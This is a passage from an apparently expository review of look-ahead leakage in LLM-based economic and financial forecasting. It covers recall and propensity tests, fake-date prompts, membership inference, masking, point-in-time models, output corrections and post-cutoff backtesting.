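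They also asked GPT-4o to forecast whether growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent, a threshold that splits past quarters roughly in half, and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6 percent of the time for quarters before that date, 98.0 percent for quarters between then and its real cutoff in October 2023, and only 40 percent for later quarters. The 40 percent is imprecise because only about seven quarters of growth figures had come out between the real cutoff and the latest version of the paper. The 98.0 percent is better evidence of leakage, since nobody forecasts quarterly growth that well.

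Crane and colleagues, in a Federal Reserve working paper, got more mixed results from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked for each figure ten times and averaged the answers. The model was fairly accurate on inflation and unemployment back to the Second World War, but missed many of the short-term swings in economic growth and industrial production. Part of the difference may be that unemployment usually changes slowly, so a rough idea of the period gives nearly the right number, while growth varies much more from quarter to quarter. Comparing the model's error with that of a simple guess, such as the average for the surrounding two years, would help separate exact recall from general knowledge of the period.

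The errors on growth also contained information from the future. Statistical agencies publish a first estimate of growth and revise it later, sometimes by a lot. Claude's answers mixed the first and revised figures, whichever one the prompt requested. If the first estimate was 2 percent and the final figure was 3 percent, a forecaster at the time had only the 2 percent. An answer of 2.5 percent therefore includes part of the later revision, even though it looks like an ordinary mistake.

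Crane and colleagues then tested whether the model's figure for one quarter was biased in the direction of the next quarter's surprise, measured against the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They found suggestive evidence that it was. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, object that this assumes the forecasters used all the information they had. If forecasters were slow to notice a recovery already visible in the data, their next error would be partly predictable, and the model's figure could be linked to it without any leakage.

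Even a model that tries to use only the information available on a given day needs to know the correct publication dates. Claude's dates were often close but sometimes a few days off. Crane and colleagues found a good chance that, on a typical day, it would treat at least one unpublished figure among the major indicators as already available. Rewording the prompt to reduce errors in one direction increased them in the other.

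For trading strategies, the most relevant question is whether a model has learned how markets reacted to particular events. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on 2,000 financial questions about January 2022 to June 2023. The models did best on questions about how events affected share prices, which the paper describes as nearly encyclopedic recall. That may overstate how much they recalled, because a model can often guess the answer from the event, for example that shares fell after a profit warning. It can't work out Nvidia's closing price on a particular day this way.

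A model may have learned a figure even if it fails to produce it in a recall test, since another prompt might work. Passing the test also doesn't show that the model uses the figure when it forecasts from a text.

### Testing whether memory affects the forecast

Gao and colleagues designed their test to show whether a model uses what it has memorised. In the June 2026 version of their paper, they ask the model the Kodak question for every company and date in the backtest. The model has to answer "up", "down" or "unknown", and the prompt contains no news. They add the probabilities of the first two answers to get what they call Lookahead Propensity:

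LAP = P(up) + P(down).

For Kodak on July 29, 2020, LAP is almost exactly 1. If a model gave "up" and "down" a probability of 0.1 each and "unknown" 0.8, LAP would be 0.2. The question has to use the date of the outcome, not the date of the article.

LAP measures only how readily the model picks a direction, so Gao and colleagues also checked whether the direction was informative, using 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 American companies from 2012 to 2023. P(up) minus P(down) predicted the day's return only in the half of the sample with higher LAP. The model had therefore learned something about the returns in that half.

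To connect this to the forecast, they split the return into a part that a good reader could have predicted from the news, μ, and a surprise, ε. The model's forecast is then

forecast = μ + γ × L × ε.

LAP measures L, which is how much of the outcome the model has memorised for that company and day. The term γ is how much of that memory enters the forecast. If γ is zero, the model doesn't use the outcomes it has memorised.

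Leakage changes the slope from a regression of returns on forecasts. The slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the forecast:

slope = [var(μ) + γL var(ε)] / [var(μ) + γ²L² var(ε)].

Suppose the predictable part makes up 1 percent of the variation in returns and γ is 0.05. The slope is 1 when L is zero, about 3.3 when L is 0.5 and about 4.8 when L is 1. The forecasts appear to work better where the model has memorised more. The test looks for this pattern with the regression

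return = a × signal + b × LAP + c × (signal × LAP) + company and date effects + error,

where the signal is 1 for a headline that the model calls good, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. A positive c is the sign of leakage.

Without the LAP terms, a one-step improvement in the signal was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When the terms were included, *a* was 0.141 and *c* was 0.162, so the same improvement was associated with a return 0.141 points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.303 points higher when LAP was 1. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP (0.415) therefore added 0.415 × 0.162, or 0.067 points, about 32 percent of the original 0.21.

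That 32 percent is not necessarily the share of the signal that comes from leakage. Estimating that share requires multiplying *c* by the average LAP, which is 0.414. The result is almost the same, but it is the leakage share only if everything that rises with LAP is leakage. Gao and colleagues claim only that the test detects leakage, not that it measures how much there is.

The difference matters more in their second application, where the model used earnings calls from 2006 to 2020 to predict companies' capital spending two quarters ahead. A one-standard-deviation rise in LAP strengthened the signal by about 12 percent. But the average LAP was 0.028, because the model nearly always answered "unknown". Multiplying LAP's effect by that average attributes less than 3 percent of the signal to memory.

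### Other explanations for the pattern

LAP fell almost to zero right after the model's training cutoff. In 2024, no company-date pair in the headline data had a LAP above 0.0001. This is good evidence that LAP comes from training on the period. The coefficient *c* was also no longer statistically significant, which Gao and colleagues take as confirmation that leakage caused the earlier pattern. But with LAP near zero for every headline, it varied so little that *c* would probably have been insignificant whatever caused the earlier pattern.

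Market volatility is another possible cause. Average LAP peaked at about 0.88 in 2020, when share prices swung widely. Good and bad headlines would go with larger gains and losses in such a year even if the model had memorised nothing. The date effects in the regression remove each day's average return, but not this difference in the size of reactions.

A sharper test would pair the older model's signals for 2024 with LAP measured on a newer model that trained on 2024 data. The older model can't have memorised those returns. If its signals still worked better on the days that the newer model had memorised, the cause would be something about those days, such as heavy news coverage, rather than leakage.

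The model's tiny leanings towards "up" or "down" still predicted capital spending after the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 2.98, although the model couldn't have memorised that spending. This is probably because the regression compared companies within an industry, while the earlier one compared each company with itself. A slight leaning towards "up" for companies that usually invest heavily would then be enough to produce the result. The no-news question can evidently pick up general knowledge about a company as well as memorised outcomes.

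The test could miss very heavy leakage. With γ at 0.9 in the example above, the slopes for L of 0, 0.5 and 1 are 1, 2.2 and 1.1, so the best-remembered days look much like the days with no memory. A forecast that copies the return has a slope of 1, as does a forecast without leakage. Gao and colleagues assume this reversal does not occur, but suggest checking for it by estimating the slope separately at different levels of LAP. The risk is smaller for a signal with only three values, because leakage makes the label right more often but not larger.

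### When the model guesses

Calculating LAP directly requires the model's probabilities, which open models and some paid services provide. Without them, a researcher can estimate LAP less precisely by asking the question repeatedly and counting the answers. With twenty answers, for example, the estimate can change only in steps of 0.05.

The test also requires a model that answers "unknown" when it has no memory of the outcome. Llama-3.3-70B did this very consistently for outcomes after its training cutoff, but many current models might not.

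Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, offer some evidence of this from newer models. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that were settled in 2023 and 2024. The prompt told the models not to invent details and let them say they didn't recognise an event, but they still sometimes reported outcomes that hadn't happened.

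If a model guesses "up" or "down" every time, LAP is always close to 1 and the regression can't compare high values with low ones. If the model guesses mainly about famous companies, LAP partly measures fame. Researchers can detect both problems by asking the model about dates after its training cutoff, where LAP should be near zero. If LAP isn't near zero there, they shouldn't use it as a measure of memory.

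Leakage may not always improve backtest results, because false memories can also make them worse. Bhaskara and colleagues found that a model's forecasts were less accurate on topics where it had recalled similar past events wrongly. The link to lower accuracy was about three times as strong for wrong recall as for no recall. This is only a correlation, and hard topics could cause both the false memories and the inaccurate forecasts.

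### Changing the date in the prompt

Eliseev and Seleznev, economists at the Bank of Russia, developed two tests that need only the model's answers. Each compares forecasts from a pair of prompts with the same economic figures but different dates. This is one pair from the first test.

| Part of the prompt | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all knowledge from after | May 15, 2002 | May 15, 2002 |
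| Today's date | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 |
| Fed's interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Economic growth | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Inflation | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Forecast the Fed's rate on | May 15, 2006 | February 15, 2031 |

A model that ignored everything after May 2002 would have the same information in both cases, so its forecasts should be the same. The second test moves the first row to May 15, 2005, the day of the real forecast, so the model may use everything up to that day. Economists usually write such prompts this way.

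Kimi-K2, an open Chinese model, gave one answer of 5.0 percent to the real-date prompt. Its explanation cited only the Fed's behaviour in the 1990s. The Fed's rate was 5 percent on May 15, 2006. The model could have reached the correct answer by good reasoning or from memory, and a single answer isn't enough to tell which.

Eliseev and Seleznev therefore collected 100 answers to each prompt for each of 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, and compared the real-date answers with the fake-date answers. If 70 of the real-date answers are at or below 1 percent but only 20 of the fake-date answers are, the gap at 1 percent is 50 percentage points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest such gap over all possible interest rates. To test whether chance could explain it, they shuffled the 200 answers into two random groups 10,000 times and counted how often the gap was at least as large.

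Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 were tested on forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth, and all three models failed both tests on every variable. A model fails overall if its answers differ clearly enough on just one of the 80 dates, after a correction for the 80 comparisons, so failing is fairly easy. But the differences were large on many dates, especially around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

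In November 2008, for example, growth was 0.8 percent, inflation 3.7 percent and the Fed's rate 1 percent. Given the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and forecast lower rates, inflation and growth, but their responses expressed more concern about inflation when they were given the fake date.

This shows that the models did not follow the instruction, but not necessarily that they used information from after the forecast date. In the first test, the prompt for November 2008 included an instruction to ignore everything after November 2005. Kimi-K2 often mentioned financial stress and rate cuts from between those dates, which a forecaster in November 2008 would also have known about.

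The second test allows that knowledge, but a failure can mean either that the model looked ahead or that it had background information on 2008 and none on 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev had to read the model explanations to find clear leakage. In one, Qwen3 was forecasting inflation from August 2008, when oil prices had only just started to fall, but it cited the sharp drop in oil and commodity prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

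A model might also respond to the year 2030 itself, perhaps because it appears often in science fiction. To check, the researchers moved the ignore-after date to August 2025, near the models' release, and compared forecasts for different future dates. Most differences between future dates were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but the gap between real and fake dates remained when both fell in the same month. With figures from February 2025, though, some of Qwen3's forecasts changed as much between future dates as between real and fake ones.

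A model that passes could still be affected by leakage, since it could use later knowledge in the same way under both dates. All three models are from 2025 and answer without a separate reasoning stage, so newer ones may follow the instruction better. Researchers can check by running the same pairs of prompts on them.

### Testing whether the text was in the training data

Computer scientists have developed other tests to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, which they call membership inference. The simplest is based on how well the model predicts each word. For a text of n words, the loss is

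loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log P(each word, given the words before it).

A low loss means the text was easy for the model to predict, perhaps because the model trained on it. Variants use only the loss on the words that were hardest to predict, or compare the loss with another model's.

In *MemGuard-Alpha*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried five such tests on seven open models, using 42,800 short prompts about 50 large American companies from 2019 to 2024. They checked whether the scores for a given prompt and date could identify which models had that date in their training period. The best tests initially seemed almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.99. When they adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUROC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about the same as guessing.

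The raw scores mostly reflected which model was being tested. The smallest version of GPT-2, with a 2019 cutoff, had an average loss of 5.16 on prompts from after its cutoff, while the larger Qwen2.5-7B, with a 2024 cutoff, averaged 2.93 on prompts from before its cutoff. For a date in 2022, only Qwen could have trained on the period, and it also has the lower loss. But Qwen's average rose only to 3.11 on prompts from after its own cutoff, so nearly all of the gap between the two models exists because Qwen is better at predicting text of any date.

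Looking at one model at a time avoids this problem, but changes over time can then look like memory. The scores for TinyLlama, one of the seven models, separated prompts from before and after its cutoff well, with an AUROC of 0.93. If memory were the reason, the separation should remain for prompts close to the cutoff. For prompts within three months of the cutoff, however, the AUROC was 0.38, worse than guessing. The higher score apparently reflected gradual changes in the prompts or prices over several years.

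A third mistake made detection look perfect. Roy and colleagues tested whether a combined score could tell dates before the model's cutoff from dates after it. The score reached an AUROC of 1.000 because its inputs included how far each date was from the cutoff, which already revealed whether the date came before or after it.

The first version of the paper used this combined score to filter trading signals and reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11. Roy and colleagues have withdrawn that result after finding several errors, such as charging trading costs to the rival strategies but not to their own. In the corrected test, leaving out the weakest model worked better than any of the filters.

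These results don't rule out membership tests for every use. The largest model tested had only 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), a tenth as many as Llama-3.3-70B, and larger models tend to memorise more. The researchers also wrote the prompt templates themselves, such as the start of a sentence giving Apple's closing price on a certain day, so the exact wording may never have been in the training data even if the price was. Real news articles and larger models would make a fairer test, but the scores would still need the same adjustments.

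### Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff

The most direct check is whether a model forecasts worse when the outcomes are not in its training data. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) asked ChatGPT to forecast American inflation. It did about as well as standard benchmarks when prompted to forecast as if from a past date, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and stale.

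Leakage could explain the fall in accuracy, but so could staleness, since a model without recent news would also do worse in real time. Some periods are also harder to forecast than others. The two applications of LAP show that simply comparing results before and after the cutoff can mislead. After the cutoff, the signal from earnings calls was less than half as strong as before, while the signal from headlines was about twice as strong. The stronger headline signal doesn't rule out leakage in the earlier backtest, because the market may have reacted more strongly to this kind of news in 2024.

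Comparing two models with different training cutoffs over the same periods would control for differences in difficulty between periods. Suppose an older model's training data stops at the end of 2023 and a newer one's at the end of 2025. They are right 60 and 62 percent of the time on 2022 data, and 55 and 70 percent of the time on 2024 data. The newer model's lead grows from 2 points to 15, and the difficulty of 2024 can't readily explain the extra 13. Some of that increase could still come from background knowledge of early 2024 that a forecaster at the time would have had, so both models should get the same recent news in their prompts.

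## Preventing look-ahead leakage

A researcher who finds leakage in a backtest, or can't rule it out, can either try to keep the model's knowledge of later events out of its forecasts or test it only on events after its training ended.

| Remedy | What it removes | Cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later knowledge | Nothing, though some answers change | Almost none | Often fails when later events matter only indirectly |
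| Masking | Clues to the company and date | An extra processing step and some lost information | Works better on short news items than on long documents |
| Point-in-time model | All text from after the cutoff, if the dates are right | Weaker language ability | Return tests going back to 2008 |
| Inference-time correction | Knowledge that the researcher can supply as training text | Two extra small models | A few narrow tests |
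| Post-cutoff test | Nothing, because the model never learned the outcomes | A short test period | Sound in principle, but often imprecise |

### Telling the model to forget

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to use only information from before a certain date. In the headline-completion test, this instruction did not reduce how much GPT-4o recalled.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested which kinds of knowledge LLMs can suppress when told to answer as if their training had stopped on a given date. It counted how often this instruction changed the answers of DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o to fit that date.

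| Type of question | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president, with a 2022 cutoff? | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean, with a cutoff around 2010? | 70.0% |
| Effects of later events | In what year were the Tokyo Olympics held, with a 2018 cutoff? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the last question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games. Forecasting tasks are most like this third type, because the prompt rarely mentions the later events that affect the outcome.

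Models trained to reason before answering did better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51 percent, compared with 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 17 percent for GPT-4o.

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, improved the instruction by having the model first state its cutoff in a sentence, then recall a relevant fact and its year. On questions about the effects of later events, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 51 to 66 percent. Asking the model to "think step by step" lowered the rate to 25 percent, perhaps because it then brought up the events it was supposed to ignore. These rates aren't comparable with those in the earlier study, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff.

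Telling a model to ignore what it learned about the outcome is not reliable enough for a backtest, even if it works two-thirds of the time. Suppose a model predicts the direction of a share price correctly 52 percent of the time without that knowledge and 95 percent of the time with it. If the instruction fails on a third of the forecasts, the backtest will show an accuracy of about 66 percent instead of 52 percent.

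These tests are also easier to score than a backtest, because the researchers know what someone in 2018 would have said about the Olympics. Nobody knows exactly what probability of recession a model without later knowledge would have given in 2007, so a researcher running a backtest can't check whether the instruction worked.

### Masking and the distraction effect

Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tried removing identifying information about companies from headlines. They replaced each company's name and the names of its best-known products with "Blahblahblah", so that a headline about a new iPhone wouldn't reveal that the company was Apple. They then asked GPT-3.5 whether each headline was good or bad for the share price, and simulated a long-short strategy based on the answers.

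One set had 129,431 web headlines about 6,723 companies. The other had 181,908 Thomson Reuters headlines about 678 companies in the S&P 500, most of them much larger than the companies in the first set. The model's training data ended in September 2021. The table gives average daily returns in basis points, before trading costs.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value of the difference |
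|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | January 2015–September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters | January 2015–September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Web | October 2021–December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021–December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

(The paper's text puts the gap in the second row at 4.37 basis points, but that figure comes from subtracting the standard deviations. The gap between the averages is 3.1.)

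Masking company names raised returns in the training period, although it should have lowered them if leakage were the main problem. Glasserman and Lin think the likely cause is a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline. In 2015, for example, Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified this as bad news for Allergan when the name was shown and good news when it was masked. Allergan's shares rose 6 percent at first, but the deal collapsed six months later and they fell 15 percent. If the model was drawing on the later collapse, that knowledge made its prediction for the next day wrong.

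The results therefore don't show that leakage was small. Leakage might have added 5 basis points a day to the original strategy while distraction took away 8, and the comparison would show only the net loss of 3. Distraction can also continue after the training cutoff, since the model's training data still includes text about the company's past. The last row of the table fits this explanation, though the evidence is borderline.

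Glasserman and Lin attribute part of the distraction effect to overconfidence. On the Thomson Reuters headlines from the training period, the original label was wrong and the masked label neutral in 4.99 percent of cases, with an average loss of 138 basis points. But in another 5.17 percent, the original label was right and the masked label neutral, with an average gain of 141 basis points. The extra trades made when the company name was visible therefore roughly broke even. They could have diluted the strategy's average return, but they aren't strong evidence of overconfidence.

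### When the model still recognises the text

Removing names is often not enough to hide a company's identity from a language model. In 2025, Joseph Engelberg and colleagues developed a stricter method called entity neutering, in which one language model removes identifying details and rewrites the text until a second model can no longer name the company. After more than 500,000 financial news articles were neutered, models identified the company no more often than by chance. Among articles whose company the models couldn't identify, the sentiment of the original and neutered versions matched more than 90 percent of the time.

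Longer documents are harder to anonymize. Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same approach on earnings calls, replacing names, places, dates and numbers with placeholders. One text still mentioned wholesale backlogs, a retail division, design centres and a change in tax law. GPT-4o correctly identified the company as Ethan Allen, a furniture business, and the period as the first quarter of 2018.

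It also identified the company in every anonymised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85 percent of calls from each of the seven largest technology companies tested. For Apple, it identified the quarter and year correctly 93.2 percent of the time. These are some of the most widely discussed companies in the world, so the rates for ordinary companies are probably lower.

A 2026 model may easily identify a text that a 2024 model couldn't recognise, so researchers should run the recognition test on the same model that makes the forecasts. Even if that model can't name the company, it may recognise the period. For example, a masked call about empty planes and closed borders clearly dates from 2020, and a model can connect that with falling share prices without knowing the airline's name.

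Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference in predictive power between the original and neutered text as an upper limit on leakage. That works only if the company's name doesn't also distract the model. In Glasserman and Lin's study, the original text was less predictive than the anonymized text during the training period, so the difference was negative and can't be an upper limit on leakage.

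If a model fails to make useful predictions from masked text, it may lack skill, or the masking may have removed facts needed for the forecast. Central bank texts are especially hard to mask because there is only one FOMC, and a statement about emergency lending in a pandemic could come from only a few meetings. Removing enough detail to hide the date would probably also remove much of the statement's policy content.

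### Training models that stop at a date

Point-in-time models avoid these problems because they are never trained on later text. The first family in the table comes from *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), the second from *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), and the third from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (Kelly, Schwab and colleagues, 2026).

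| | ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT | DatedGPT | PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 149 million and 1.55 billion | 1.3 billion | Up to 4 billion |
| Yearly cutoffs | 1999–2024 | 2013–2024 | 2013–2024 |
| Training method | Extend the previous year's model | Start again for each year | Extend the previous year's model |
| Training text | 7 billion tokens up to 1999, then 65 billion more | About 100 billion tokens per model | 1 trillion tokens for the largest |

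Text from before 2000 is scarce, so He and colleagues trained their first models on the same 7 billion tokens many times. Each DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours on one A100, an AI chip. A university can afford that, but training a leading commercial model costs far more.

The main difficulty is dating the text. Yan and colleagues date each web page by when an automated program copied it, because a page copied in 2015 can't contain anything written in 2016, even if its stated publication date is wrong.

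Models also need examples of how to follow instructions, which other language models usually write. Yan and colleagues had a current model write questions and answers using only words from a dated document, plus common words like "and" and "which". This keeps out later facts, but the current model still determines which topics the questions cover. Given a web page from January 2020 that briefly mentions a new virus, it might write about the virus because its training data includes what happened next. This effect is probably small, but the word restriction can't prevent it.

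Songrun He and colleagues checked ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT for leaks by having the models complete sentences about events after their training cutoffs. For "In 2020, the ___ pandemic", the ChronoBERT version with a 2019 cutoff answered "influenza", and the 2020 version answered "coronavirus". No version in either family named any of the six test events before it happened, or any first-term president before the relevant cutoff. A handful of sentences can't rule out small leaks, but these would have exposed a serious error in the dates of the training text.

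The same example shows a disadvantage of yearly cutoffs. In a backtest, the 2019 model interprets news from November 2020, when every investor had known about Covid-19 for months. Its results may therefore understate what a forecaster could have done at the time.

### What the smaller scale costs

ChronoBERT performed well on tasks that suit an encoder. The 1999 version scored 84.7 on GLUE, a set of language tests, compared with 84.5 for the original BERT and 86.3 for Llama 3.1, which has more than 50 times as many parameters. ChronoGPT was weaker for its size. Its first version scored 37 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short description, while GPT-2 XL, an older model of similar size, scored 48 percent.

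Kelly and colleagues argue that excluding later text from training reduces performance "very little" if the model is large enough. These are their results on common-sense tests, as percentages.

| Test | ChronoGPT, 2024 | PIT-4B, 2024 | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 66.5 | 78.9 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| Plausible endings (HellaSwag) | 43.9 | 72.2 | 62.0 | 76.0 |
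| Easy science questions (ARC-easy) | 52.5 | 54.4 | 72.2 | 81.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 60.4 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 79.0 |
| Average of all seven tests | 48.9 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 69.2 |

The larger model clearly improves on ChronoGPT, but "very little" is too generous. It averages 11 points below Google's Gemma model of the same size and slightly below the Gemma model with a quarter of the parameters. It is weakest on science questions and questions about a passage. The instruction-tuned version met only about 31 percent of the requirements in a test of simple instructions, such as length limits and required words.

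These models are therefore more practical for producing embeddings, or for fine-tuning on a narrow task, than for following a long chain of prompts like the Bundesbank's. Their developers tested them on general language tasks and stock returns, so a researcher would need to measure the models' accuracy on stance before using them to score FOMC statements. Fine-tuning them on labels written today could also reintroduce hindsight, because the annotators know how each episode ended.

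### Correcting a large model's output

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, try to keep the ability of a large model while suppressing what it learned after a certain date. They train one small model on text with the knowledge to be forgotten and another on text with the knowledge to be kept. For each possible next word, the correction is

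corrected score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score),

where α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model scores "up" at 3 and "down" at 1, which gives "up" a probability of 88 percent. The forget model's scores are 2.5 and 0.5, while the keep model scores both words at 1. With α equal to 1, the corrected scores are 3 + (1 − 2.5) = 1.5 for "up" and 1 + (1 − 0.5) = 1.5 for "down". The two answers are now equally likely. A second version of the method simply blocks the words that the forget model favours most strongly over the keep model.

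The correction runs three models for every word. Merchant and Levy used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with two 4-billion-parameter helpers, which takes about 30 percent more computing than running the large model alone, but far less than training a new one. The correction also requires the scores for all possible next words, which closed services generally don't provide.

In one test, the method sharply reduced the large model's recall of company mergers it had memorised and barely lowered its score on a general knowledge test. In a second test, the researchers asked the model to choose airline shares. They trained the forget model on reports about Southwest and United from 2014 to 2016 and the keep model on reports from 2022 to 2024, and the correction shifted the model's choices as intended.

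A backtest requires removing everything the model learned about events after a given date, including indirect effects that nobody thought to put in the text used to correct it. The airline test does the reverse, removing old knowledge and keeping new knowledge. The merger test targets deals that the researchers could list in advance. Neither test shows whether the corrected model forecasts like one trained only on text from before the date.

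The method is also sensitive to formatting. If the large model is about to write a company's name where a small model predicts a ticker symbol, the difference in their scores reflects formatting, not leakage.

In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) propose a related correction, FinCAD, which doesn't retrain the model. It finds a prompt that brings out the model's memory of past outcomes, then uses that prompt to suppress the memory when the model answers. The strength of the correction varies with the company and date, which is sensible because models remember famous companies better.

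### How much leakage the dated models find

Researchers can also estimate leakage by comparing the results of dated models with those of models that have seen later text. The two main estimates seem to conflict. He and colleagues call leakage "modest", while Yan and colleagues report a premium of 26.4 basis points per standard deviation (t = 10.65).

| | He and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
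| Headlines | Dow Jones, 2008–2023 | 61,290 company-days, 2014–2024 |
| What the model produces | An embedding, which a regression turns into a return forecast | A label: good, neutral or bad |
| Model with later knowledge | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | The 2024 version of DatedGPT |
| Sharpe ratio without later knowledge | 4.80 (ChronoBERT), 4.92 (ChronoGPT) | 3.20 |
| Sharpe ratio with later knowledge | 4.90 | 3.65 |

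Using the 2024 model for every year, instead of the model available at the time, raised the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the label from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points, an increase of 4.7 basis points, or about 17 percent. The 26.4 basis points do not measure how much leakage raised the backtest's results.

The larger number comes from the regression

next-day return = β₁ × dated label + β₂ × (latest label − dated label) + company and date effects + error.

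When the two models agree, the term in brackets is zero. The estimate of β₂ is 0.472, so if the dated model labels a headline neutral and the latest one labels it good, the next day's return is on average 0.472 percentage points higher than if both had labeled it neutral. Multiplying 0.472 by the standard deviation of the disagreement, about 0.56, gives 26.4 basis points.

Even this doesn't measure only leakage. If two analysts who don't know the future label the same headlines, they will make different mistakes, so the second analyst's labels will add information to the first's and β₂ will be positive. Reversing the test would measure what the dated label adds to the latest one. The published coefficients imply roughly 13 basis points per standard deviation, even though the dated model can't have learned the outcomes.

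The latest model's advantage in this comparison, 26 against 13, could come from leakage or from better language ability. Yan and colleagues argue that better training data is an unlikely cause, because each model trained on about the same amount of text. But average scores on their language tests rose from 39.4 for the 2013 version to 41.8 for the 2024 one, so better language ability may explain some of the advantage.

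Comparing the 2019 and 2020 versions could help separate the two causes. Both would label headlines from 2020, which only the 2020 version's training data covers, and from 2022, which is after both versions' training data ends. If the 2020 version outperformed the 2019 version by more on the 2020 headlines than on the 2022 headlines, leakage would be the likely reason.

He et al. have a different problem, because their main comparison is between different kinds of model. Llama could have gained from leakage and lost about as much from interpreting old news with newer vocabulary. He et al. also compared versions of their own models, and those with later cutoffs generally did no better than the version available at the time. A large net benefit from later knowledge is therefore unlikely, but a gain from leakage could still have been offset by a loss from newer vocabulary.

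The estimates conflict less than they appear to. In the ChronoBERT study, a regression trained on earlier months converts embeddings into forecasts, so a memory helps only if it appears in the embedding in a way that predicted returns in those months. A model that labels headlines directly can use its memory of a single event, such as the jump in Kodak's shares. But embeddings can also leak memorized information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that embeddings of unfinished sentences containing a date and the name of an economic statistic, but not its value, helped predict inflation and unemployment.

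The PIT models offer some support for this explanation because researchers have tested them using both embeddings and headline labels. When Kelly and colleagues built monthly portfolios from the models' embeddings for 2014 to May 2020, the versions with later knowledge had no clear advantage. When Yan and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter model to label headlines, later knowledge raised its Sharpe ratio from 3.37 to 3.52 and gave a premium of 40.1 basis points on the disagreement measure. The two tests also used different periods and trading frequencies, so the type of output may not be the only reason for the different results.

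These results don't put an upper bound on leakage in the models that most researchers use. The largest model in the main comparisons has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model in which the Lookahead Propensity test found signs of leakage. Researchers can't infer from modest leakage in ChronoGPT that leakage is also modest in Claude or GPT.

### Testing after the cutoff

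Testing a model on events after its training cutoff avoids most of these problems and lets researchers use a large model. This is easiest when the model's weights are published, because researchers can keep the exact model and run it offline.

Closed models are harder to use this way because the companies that provide them may change or withdraw them. The companies may also add newer information after the main round of training, so a stated cutoff is not always reliable.

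Researchers can check a model's training cutoff themselves. With an open model, they can measure how well it predicts the words of news headlines from each quarter. For the 2020 version of DatedGPT, headlines became steadily harder to predict after 2020. For models that output "I don't know" instead of a guess, researchers can check the cutoff with a recall test like the one by Gao and colleagues. A gap of a few months between the cutoff and the start of the test period is also sensible, in case the training data includes some later text.

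The clean test period starts after a model's training data ends, so it changes when the model is replaced. Suppose a fund uses a model whose training data ends in December 2025 and tests it on January to November 2026. The fund then switches to a model with a cutoff of August 2026. The new model may interpret text better, but only September to November are clean for testing it, and the earlier results apply to a model the fund no longer uses.

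Keeping the old model allows a longer test, because the clean period after its training cutoff grows every month. This is why Lopez-Lira and Tang could test GPT-4 on 32 months of headlines. But the model may be out of date by the end of a long test. A fund could run both models, keeping the old one as a benchmark while the new one builds up its own record.

A short clean period is also weak evidence that an earlier backtest was sound. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that in a small sample, real skill and undetected memorisation can produce statistically indistinguishable results. A strategy that returned 30 percent a year in the backtest and an annualised 10 percent over three clean months may have lost the benefit of leakage or had a bad quarter.

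### Later pages in web search

A point-in-time or post-cutoff test can still leak if the model searches the web. Suppose a researcher in December 2026 asks a model to forecast the FOMC's October 28 decision using only information available on October 27. Even if the model's training ended months earlier, a search can return an article reporting the decision.

Limiting the search to pages dated before October 28 helps, but web pages change. An article first published on October 26 may have a later update at the bottom, or a sidebar with the headline "Fed holds rates". The order of the results can also reveal later events. If a search for "banks at risk", limited to early 2023, puts an obscure article about Silicon Valley Bank first, the reason may be that thousands of people linked to it after the bank failed that March.

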